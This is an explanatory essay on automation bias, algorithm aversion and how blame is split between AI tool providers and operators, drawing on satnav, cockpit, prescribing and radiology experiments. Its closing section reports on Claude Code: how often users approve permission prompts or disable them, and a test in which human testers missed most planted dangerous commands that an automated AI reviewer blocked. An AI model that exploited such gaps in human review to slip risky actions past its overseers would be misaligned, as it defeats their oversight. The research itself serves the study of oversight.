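# Do operators use AI tools as provided, and who is responsible when harm follows?

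## What it means to use a tool as provided

When an AI tool plays a part in some harm, people usually look for an explanation from the provider, which designed and supplied the tool, and the operator, the person or organisation that used it. (AI companies also call the business customers who build on their models "operators"; the word has its wider sense here.) How much of the blame belongs to each depends partly on whether the operator used the tool as provided. Engineers and psychologists were asking that question about autopilots and alarms decades before anyone asked it about chatbots, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

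A lorry driver who follows a satnav made for cars can end up at a bridge too low for the lorry, because the device plans routes that suit a car. Network Rail's *Prevention of Bridge Strikes* (2012), a guide for professional drivers from the company that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, warned that car systems "will not avoid low bridges". The British government notice *Is your satnav fit for purpose?* repeated the warning in 2021, after a year with 1,624 bridge strikes. Network Rail's *Mind the height* (2026) reports 1,706 strikes in 2025/26, which cost about £13.25 million in delays, cancellations and repairs. These totals cover every cause, so they don't show how many strikes happened because a driver followed a satnav.

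Did this driver use the satnav as provided? The driver obeyed every instruction and left every setting alone, which sounds like a yes. But the maker sold the device for cars. "Use as provided" has three parts, and the answer differs between them:

- **Following the output:** the operator acts on what the tool recommends, or lets stand what it does.
- **Keeping the settings:** the operator leaves the defaults in place, a default being whatever applies if nobody changes anything.
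- **Staying within the intended purpose:** the operator uses the tool for what the provider specifies in its instructions, terms and marketing (the EU AI Act gives "intended purpose" a statutory definition).

The cases below, all invented, show how the parts come apart.

| Case | Follows the output | Keeps the settings | Stays within the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry driver follows a car satnav, straight from the box | Yes | Yes | No |
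| A driver with a lorry satnav switches off its obstacle alarm and follows the route | Yes | No | Yes |
| A driver with a lorry satnav sees a height sign and leaves the route | No | Yes | Yes |
| A letting agent screens tenants with a chatbot whose terms forbid it, and accepts every answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clinic makes its scan-reading software less sensitive, and its doctors still dismiss most alerts | No | No | Yes |

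Even these yes-or-no answers are slightly too simple. Providers expect operators to change some defaults. The 2021 notice tells haulage companies that their drivers must know how to set the alarm for nearby obstacles, so a driver who never adjusts it has kept the settings as provided and is worse off. Many AI providers also tell operators to check the output before acting on it, so an operator who follows all of it unchecked is breaking the instructions. It is therefore usually a mistake to ask whether people use tools as provided without saying which part is in question. An experiment in which people accept bad advice is evidence about the first part, but it is very little evidence about whether companies buy software for jobs that the terms rule out.

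### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, a researcher at the technology company Honeywell, defined four terms for how people interact with automation. *Use* means that the people who work with automation voluntarily switch it on or off. *Misuse* means that they rely on it too much, which can lead them to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. *Disuse* means that they neglect it, commonly because of false alarms. *Abuse* means that designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how people will perform alongside it, so the human job becomes a by-product of the automation.

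Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to designers who set an alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, for illustration, that the condition is present in one check out of 10,000, and that the alarm catches 99% of real cases but also sounds in 1% of harmless ones. In a million checks, it will sound correctly 99 times and wrongly about 10,000 times. An operator who hears about a hundred false alarms for every true one will probably start ignoring them, and the designer could have predicted this.

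Abuse is the term that bears most directly on blame, because Parasuraman and Riley hold that it can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator's apparent failing may therefore have started with someone else's decision. For example, a haulage company that hands out car satnavs without training makes it more likely that a driver will trust one too much.

The word "misuse" has since picked up another meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fraud, blackmail and the development of biological weapons. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading "misuses" the software in the 1997 sense by following it too closely, whereas a fraudster misuses a chatbot by using it for purposes that aren't permitted. Here, *over-reliance* means following a tool more than its reliability warrants, and *misuse* means using it outside its intended purpose or the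 provider's rules, whether from malice or carelessness. The driver with the car satnav may well have done both. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats the older sense of "misuse" as over-reliance, and pairs "disuse" with under-reliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues also report that computing research usually defines over-reliance as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when one should not. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. A definition based only on whether the output was wrong is easy to measure but a poor guide to blame. If an adviser is right 94 times in 100 and there is no other information, it is sensible to follow the adviser every time, even though the advice will be wrong six times.

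### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated cues, or their absence, despite available evidence against them. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into *errors of commission*, which are acting on a tool's wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, which are failing to act because the tool gave no warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives examples from the cockpit. A pilot commits the first kind of error by shutting down a healthy engine because an automated checklist wrongly recommends it. A pilot commits the second by failing to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan. The driver using the satnav can also make either error, by following a route past a sign that gives the bridge's height, or by reading the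 sign and carrying on because the obstacle alarm didn't sound.

The phrase "despite available evidence" does a lot of work in that definition. For Jovchevski and colleagues, a pilot who follows a faulty instruction while the instruments show a discrepancy displays automation bias, and a pilot who does the same with nothing to contradict the instruction does not. They also leave out operators whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. In both excluded cases the operator followed a bad output, and in both the explanation lies mostly with whoever built the tool or organised the work. (They further separate a weak bias, where the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong one, where the operator sees it and follows the machine anyway.)

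*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early laboratory study that measured the two errors. In the study, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and only one student followed none.

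The participants were students at a computer, with no lives at stake, so the error rates may not carry over to a real cockpit. Students with the aid estimated that about 82% of its directions were correct, when 94% were. They over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' point that over-reliance is a behavior, not an attitude. An operator who says they doubt a tool may still rely on it. Students with the aid also responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A tool can improve overall performance and still cause particular errors that the operator would otherwise have avoided.

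The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of automated advice in favour of human judgement even when the advice is better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency and introduced it with the example of a satnav. Many drivers lose confidence in the device when it picks a slower road by mistake, but shrug off the same mistake when they make it themselves. In the paper's five studies, people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the model perform, and therefore sometimes err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

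An *override* is an operator's decision to act against a tool's output, and it does not necessarily reflect aversion. The driver who turns away from a low bridge overrides the satnav and is right to do so. A group that shows little automation bias does not necessarily show much aversion either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that heavy over-reliance rules out aversion, but that the absence of over-reliance may just mean that people follow good advice and reject bad. Both tendencies also depend on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. This evidence concerns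 preferences, though, and an employee whose company has already installed the software may have no choice about using it.

### Recommended and executed actions

A *machine-recommended* action is one that the tool proposes and a person approves. Military decision-support systems work this way, at least in principle. Kahn and colleagues adopt a definition under which a human expert can accept or reject the software's suggestions. A *machine-executed* action is one that a person has delegated to the tool, which carries it out without needing approval each time. An autopilot holding its altitude is an old example, and an AI agent that edits files and sends messages is a newer one.

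When a task is delegated to an agent, nobody approves the individual steps, so the operator follows the tool's output simply by leaving it running. The operator's choices come earlier, in picking the task, settings and permissions, and later, in watching and stepping in. Errors of omission become the main worry. If the agent consults other software, errors can occur where no person is looking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) applies the older terms to that situation, counting a commission error when an AI agent that had the right answer drops it after another tool returns a false finding.

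In practice the line between approving and delegating is blurry. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares AI assistants with the tools examiners previously had to cope with. A calculator does not decide what to compute, but an assistant can often do the whole task, so a person can paste in the question and send back the reply. That person has formally approved the answer but, for most purposes, has delegated the task. Approval can also become less meaningful over time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the human nominally in charge of a diagnosis may become steadily less able to catch the system's errors. A person's sign-off on an AI recommendation is therefore weak evidence of how much judgement they exercised.

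### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. One is *causal responsibility*, which concerns what brought the harm about. Under a common test, an act or feature is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Many things meet this test, including the route, the driver's decision to follow it and the height of the lorry.

*Moral responsibility* is narrower, since it concerns who deserves blame. Philosophers have usually set two conditions for it, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing. The lorry driver could brake and could read the sign. For the satnav's maker, the questions are whether it knew that lorry drivers were buying the car model and whether it could have made the device prompt for the vehicle's height. Some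 philosophers argue that nobody meets both conditions when a tool acts by itself in ways that neither party could predict or stop. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

*Legal responsibility* is whatever a court or regulator will enforce, and it has two main forms. Under *fault liability*, a party pays because it did something wrong, most often by being negligent, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Under *strict liability*, a party pays for certain harms however careful it was. Someone suing a product's maker under strict liability must still show that the product caused the harm and, usually, that it was defective. The operator's conduct also matters in these cases because courts commonly judge a product by the uses its maker could have foreseen.

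More than one party can be responsible for the same harm. After a lorry hit a bridge in St Helens, England, a traffic commissioner, one of the officials who license British haulage companies, found that the driver's unprofessional conduct was the primary cause. The driver lost the right to drive heavy lorries for six months. The commissioner also found that the haulage company could have done more, and permanently curtailed its licence. The published account does not mention a satnav. Under guidance from the Traffic Commissioners, companies and drivers both have a duty to take all practical steps to prevent such collisions. AI tools tend to involve more parties. Bengio and colleagues list model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and conclude that it is still uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate, particularly as agents work with less human oversight.

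### What depends on the answer

How operators use their tools bears on negligence and on both conditions for moral blame, control and knowledge. If most operators use a tool as provided, a provider that picks a default or lets a known error through is in effect deciding what thousands of them will do, and it can predict this. The provider then has considerable control and knowledge, and a warning to "always check the output" is a weak defence if hardly anyone checks. Operators would still be responsible for choosing the tool and for ignoring evidence in front of them, but it would be odd to hold each of them solely responsible for a mistake that nearly everyone in their position makes.

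If operators rarely use a tool as provided, and instead routinely override its outputs, change its settings and find new purposes for it, the provider's design choices would explain less of what happens and better defaults would prevent less harm. The operator would have more of the control and more of the relevant knowledge.

A departure from the design does not always clear the provider, because it may be both common and easy to predict. Lawyers call it *foreseeable misuse* when a provider could reasonably have expected it from ordinary human behaviour. Lorry drivers' use of car satnavs is a fair example, since Network Rail was warning against it in 2012. Responsibility falls most clearly on the operator when the provider could neither have expected the departure nor have prevented it at reasonable cost. A count of departures therefore needs to come with a description of what the operators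 did and what the provider knew about it.

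## Experiments on following machine advice

Using a tool as provided has three parts, and following its output is the easiest to test in a laboratory, because researchers can deliberately make the tool give wrong advice and see what people do. In the standard design, people make a series of decisions with and without an automated aid. The researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count how often someone abandons a right judgement for the aid's wrong one.

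To tell whether machine advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. For example, software might mark a tumour on a normal scan. If a doctor had judged the scan normal and then changes the diagnosis, the advice has caused an error. If the doctor had already mistakenly diagnosed a tumour, the advice has changed nothing. A doctor who judges a scan normal and dismisses the software when it correctly marks a tumour has relied on it too little.

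Many experiments can show that bad advice does harm, but don't record how many individual judgements it reversed. Some compare people who have the aid with people who don't, and others compare the same people's results on good and bad advice. The error rates in this literature range from about 7% to about 80%, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

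### Pilots, prescribers and radiologists

The early experiments come from aviation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews a simulated emergency that involved shutting down an engine. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used one of two electronic versions. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an Aviation Today article that seems to draw on this experiment without naming it, reports that 75% of crews with an automated checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. The automated checklist therefore accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

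Mosier and colleagues thought the automated checklists discouraged crews from gathering information, because a crew could read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of the instruments. They drew the same conclusion about crews who worked from memory, so the danger extends beyond machines, and any routine that lets people act without checking may have a similar effect.

Aviation Today also describes an experiment in which a cockpit alert system gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Operators' descriptions of how they treat a tool are evidently a poor guide to how they use it.

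In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe prescription. For three patients, the prescribing software made no checks, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly flagged the unsafe prescription. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe prescription and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. The students always had a standard drug reference at hand, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that "you should always double check".

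| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student misses the unsafe prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withholds a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students without any software missed 49.1% of the unsafe prescriptions. The faulty software raised that by 29 percentage points, to 77.8%, while the working software lowered it by 41, to 8.3%. Suppose a hospital's software catches a share *p* of unsafe prescriptions, and its doctors behave like these students. They would miss 8.3% × *p* + 77.8% × (1 − *p*) of them, which is lower than 49.1% whenever *p* is above about 0.41. If the software caught 95%, the doctors would miss about 12%. So a tool can be well worth having even when doctors rely on it much too heavily, at least as measured by missed unsafe prescriptions. The false alarms are harder to excuse, because students almost never withheld those drugs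 without prompting.

The most alarming results come from studies of radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast X-rays for *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists placed each image in one of the standard categories for how suspicious it looked. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

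These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they overstate the harm that the bad advice did. If an inexperienced reader would have scored 60% unaided, for example, the 60-point drop combines a 20-point gain from the good suggestions with a 40-point loss from the bad ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start are also somewhat artificial, though a real product with a good record would build up trust in much the same way.

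*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% with the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and didn't change for very experienced readers. Each of these percentages rests on just 30 ratings. Experience seems to protect people in both scan-reading experiments, though the mammography results suggest that the protection is far from complete.

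### How the measure changes the answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, to estimate without AI what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Most of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI system's predictions on the screen, which produced 560 assisted estimates. The AI was a working detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

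An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the tumour content that a type of DNA test requires. In 67 cases, an expert moved an estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38.

The rate of over-reliance depends on what it is measured against. The 38 cases of over-reliance are about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. The researchers give this rate, and it falls within the range of 6% to 11% that they quote from an earlier review of other medical fields. But the same 38 cases are about 57% of the 67 changed judgements, which means that when experts switched to the AI's side, they were more often wrong than right to do so. Someone could therefore accurately cite the first figure to reassure a hospital or the second to worry it.

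Neither number measures how well the experts resisted bad advice. That would require dividing the 38 by the number of times a right first estimate met a wrong prediction, which Rosbach and colleagues don't report. If there were 100 such cases, the experts gave way in 38% of them, and if there were 250, they gave way in 15%. In many of the 560 estimates, the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so the 7% doesn't mean that the experts resisted bad advice 93% of the time.

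People who judge percentages by eye often give a slightly different answer when asked again two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 67 changes would probably have happened anyway.

The AI did improve the estimates on average. Without time pressure, the typical error shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with a ten-second countdown it shrank from 15.3 to 12.2. However, the 67 switches moved nine more estimates to the wrong side of the 25% line than to the correct side. For a patient whose test depends on that line, those switches may matter more than the smaller average error.

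### Clinicians who decided first

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. Because the two diagnoses came one after the other, a change can be attributed to the advice much more safely than in the pathology experiment. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

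When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 28% of cases on average and otherwise kept their own. The switching rate ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays.

Separating the disagreements by who was right is more useful. Cabitza and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, and the pooled values in their text and table differ somewhat, so the conversions here are rough. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned about one right diagnosis for every five they kept. When it was right, they kept nearly two wrong diagnoses for every one they corrected. Participants were therefore more likely to change their diagnosis when the AI was right, but in both cases they usually kept it.

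The paper calls this reluctance *self-anchoring bias*, the tendency to stick with one's own first answer when good advice contradicts it. It concludes that this bias is more common and more harmful than automation bias, and that the usual worry about over-reliance has been one-sided. The exception was the spinal X-ray experiment, where specialists accepted most of the good corrections, but it included only seven people and 12 images.

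*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, also 2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. The two papers appear to share much of their data, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI in 79% of cases, but only 7% of its recommendations led someone to change their mind and agree with it. In most cases of agreement, the clinicians had already reached the same answer before seeing the advice. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of obedience, which is a serious problem for records that show only how often operators accepted a tool's suggestion.

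### Stubbornness and algorithm aversion

People also discount advice from other people, so self-anchoring may have little to do with machines. Psychologists measure it with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from zero if they ignore it to one if they adopt it completely. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's opinion, although moving about halfway would generally be sensible if the adviser is independent and well-intentioned. The experts in their own study averaged 0.51 on a variant of this measure, and an earlier study of family doctors who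 assessed cancer risk with an algorithm found 0.54. On this evidence, doctors give an algorithm's advice more weight than people usually give advice.

The experts also took some account of the quality of the AI's predictions. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.74 to the AI and 0.26 to the expert's own view. When the AI was further from the truth, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64, so the experts still moved some of the way towards the worse predictions. Part of the difference in weights is probably an artefact, because an expert whose first estimate was unusually bad would tend to do better two weeks later even without seeing the AI's prediction.

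Algorithm aversion and automation bias are probably both real, and they appeared in different tasks. The people who turned against the statistical model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had to choose one forecaster for a whole series of decisions, whereas a radiologist with an AI can accept one suggestion and reject the next. The same person could also show either aversion or bias, depending on what the tool has done recently. The radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten good suggestions in a row, and might have followed the system less if it had begun with ten bad ones.

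Labelling advice as "AI" may make little difference to whether people follow it. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 295 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and saw a prediction next to every face. Half believed the predictions came from an AI and half from humans. In both groups, the researchers made exactly half of the predictions wrong.

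When the advice was wrong, participants gave the same wrong answer for 17.9 of 40 faces if they thought it came from an AI, and for 16.7 if they thought it came from humans. Their overall agreement with the advice did not differ significantly between the groups. Not all of these errors came from following the advice. In an earlier study that supplied the faces, people without advice were right about 67% of the time, so participants would have got about 13 of the 40 wrong anyway. Good advice raised accuracy to about 76% and bad advice lowered it to about 57%, leaving overall accuracy at 66%, almost the same as without advice.

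That is what one would expect if people let any adviser sway them a little when they are unsure. Pearson and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring, since participants followed the good advice much more often than the bad. They also mention a less reassuring experiment, in which people working with a simulated facial recognition system did worse than the system alone. The participants overturned some of its correct answers and failed to overturn its mistakes. They both under-relied and over-relied on the system in the same task, and both made the results worse.

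### Saving effort and trusting too much

Researchers have two main explanations for why people follow bad advice. One is that people are saving effort, since checking takes time and attention and they can skip it by following the aid. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an early version of this argument by Skitka and colleagues, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think carefully about the information they have. If this is right, people with an aid should spend less time looking at the evidence. They should also rely on the aid more when they are hurried or the task is hard, and less when checking is easy.

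The other explanation is that people trust the tool too much. They think it is more reliable than it is, or more reliable than they are, so they side with it even after looking at the evidence. If so, their reliance should depend on what they think of the tool and of their own ability. Beginners should follow it most, and everyone should follow it less after seeing it fail. Making the evidence easier to check would not help much, because they have already seen it.

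Eye movements provide the most direct support for the effort explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes a study in which readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. The readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The pathologists' behaviour also fits this explanation, as their reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had a ten-second countdown.

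Other results do not fit well with the idea that people follow software to save effort. The pathologists abandoned 19 correct estimates with the countdown and 19 without it, although the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. Lyell and colleagues varied the difficulty of their prescribing task by including six pieces of information in some scenarios and 17 in others, and by interrupting students during some of the easier ones. If the students were following the software to save effort, they should have over-relied on it more in the harder and interrupted scenarios, but the study found no significant difference.

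Lyell and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which some people examined everything they needed to spot the error and still followed the wrong advice. This favours trust as the explanation, or at least some failure of thinking other than laziness. A correlation in the face experiment also supports this. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones when they had AI advice, but not when they had human advice. However, people who like AI may also differ in other ways.

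Both explanations predict the advantage of experience, so it can't show which is right. A senior radiologist has more reason for self-confidence, but can also check a suggestion faster. Among the pathologists, more experience and greater confidence in the unaided estimates were each associated with less reliance on the AI, while greater confidence in the *assisted* estimates was associated with more. Trust may have made people follow the AI, or having the AI agree with them may have made them feel sure.

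People's reports of their own trust explain surprisingly little about whether they follow advice. The pilots said that a fire message wasn't enough to act on, but they acted on it anyway. The undergraduates in Skitka's flight simulation underrated their aid and still followed it. Among participants who judged faces, those who said they had always used the advice agreed with it on only about 50 of 80 faces. If trust does determine whether people follow advice, it must be closer to a habit than to an opinion.

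Probably both explanations are true of some people some of the time, but they have different implications for blame. An organisation contributes to the error if the workload it sets leaves operators no time for checks. When operators trust a tool too much, blame depends partly on who gave them that impression. In the prescribing experiment, for example, the researchers described the alerts as "highly accurate" but supplied software that failed in half of the scenarios where it was switched on. A provider who did that to a hospital could hardly put all the blame on the doctors.

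### Warnings, explanations and deciding first

Telling people to be careful is the easiest remedy, but it has worked poorly. The medical students had clear instructions to check every alert, and the pilots had a reminder about the other signs of fire, yet both groups still made many errors. Neither experiment had a comparison group without a warning, so the warnings may have prevented some errors.

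A more ambitious remedy is to have the tool explain its advice, in the hope that users will spot bad reasons. Campagner and colleagues compared plain advice with explained advice and found mixed results. When clinicians reading knee scans had little confidence in their own answers, every change they made after plain advice was an improvement, but after explained advice they made more changes for the worse than for the better. Among trainees reading spinal X-rays, only explained advice significantly helped.

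The wider literature is just as inconsistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies in which people used AI to analyse data or make decisions. Some researchers found that users spent longer considering a recommendation when they also saw evidence against it, and others found that this only gave users more work. An explanation may also backfire by making the tool look more authoritative. Rosbach and colleagues, who showed their experts explanations next to every prediction, acknowledge that the explanations may have increased the over-reliance they measured.

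The most promising idea is to have people decide before they see the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that those who form a view first can use the tool more appropriately and decide more accurately. In the clinician experiments, every participant decided first and over-reliance was modest, which fits this pattern.

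But those same clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Cabitza and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's opinion first, so they could not measure how much the procedure contributed to this. It may well have contributed, since a doctor who has already recorded a diagnosis has a reason to defend it. Deciding first might therefore lead operators to reject good advice instead of following bad advice, which helps when the operator is usually more accurate than the tool and hurts when the tool is more accurate. It also requires the operator to do the whole job before getting any help, and many organisations buy these tools to save time.

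Another approach is to combine the operator's judgement with the machine's output mathematically, so that the operator doesn't have to weigh one against the other. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites an experiment in which combining the ratings of one trained facial examiner and one algorithm gave perfect accuracy. This approach prevents operators from deferring to the machine, but it also means they no longer make the final decision, which removes much of the usual case for holding them responsible.

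### From the laboratory to working operators

The participants in these experiments were often not real operators. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the studies with it asked online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to judge questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did realistic work and still showed automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias in this literature comes from participants who had no reason to care.

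That reading is plausible, and it should lower confidence in results from paid volunteers. However, it rests on only 13 studies, which also differed in task difficulty and the kind of AI. The mammography experiment also fits it poorly, because the participants were radiologists reading mammograms and they followed wrong suggestions in large numbers.

Another difference from working life is how often the aids failed.

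| Experiment | Participants | How often the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions |
| Cabitza and colleagues | More than 300 medical professionals | About 1 in 5, in most of the experiments |
| Pearson and colleagues | 295 online participants | 40 of 80 predictions |

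Researchers need the tool to make frequent errors so that they have enough cases to count. A hospital would probably stop using a tool that failed this often. It is unclear which way this difference biases the results. An operator who sees one error a month may stop looking for them, which would make over-reliance worse than it is in the laboratory. But an operator who has used the same tool for two years may also know which cases it gets wrong, which a participant cannot learn in a single session.

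There is some evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need. That rate is much lower than the mammography figures, but still high enough to harm many people if the software is widely used.

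Almost all of these aids gave a short output, such as an alert, a category or a percentage. A language model can also give a fluent argument for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that confident prose will make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but it found no studies that had tested this directly. An argument could also make experts less likely to accept a wrong answer, because it gives them more to find fault with.

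Experiments are still the best evidence that bad advice causes errors, because the researchers control when the advice is bad and know the right answer. But operators at work often have choices that the participants lacked. The students couldn't turn down the sensitivity of the alerts, and the radiologists couldn't switch the system off, swap it for another product or use it for a kind of scan that its maker had excluded.

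## Records of how operators use deployed systems

Software often logs when operators accept a tool's output, change its settings or switch it off. These logs cover far more decisions than experiments do, and they record people doing their real jobs. Their main weakness is that they seldom show which decision was correct. If a police officer leaves a computer's risk score unchanged, researchers can't tell from the log whether the officer agreed with it, or whether a more careful officer would have changed it.

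### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The richest records come from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf. Until August 2026, one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, asked by default for the user's permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out how it intends to do a job.

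The gap probably exists because people have opinions about what the agent should build but few about the individual steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four such exchanges, so someone who checked everything would check around 40 actions, most of them dull. Users can also reject a plan to refine it, so the 39% doesn't mean that two plans in five were bad.

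Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions, which let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% whose rules allowed any command outright and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

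These developers mostly followed the tool's output, but a large share of them changed its settings. Both habits led to less checking. Strictly speaking, changing the settings departs from the design, but it was so common and so visible to Anthropic that it is hard to call unforeseeable.

### A test with planted commands

The 97% approval rate does not show that users were careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, and somebody who approves 97% may be too cautious. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It planted commands it knew were dangerous to test whether people would notice them.

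The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked with the agent in an environment created only for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

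The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Readers can work out from the published totals how the testers' rejections and auto mode's blocks overlapped.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
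|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the automatic check and a human reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), six more than the automatic check alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval may have become a habit. Or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, in which case the fall partly reflects which testers remained. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

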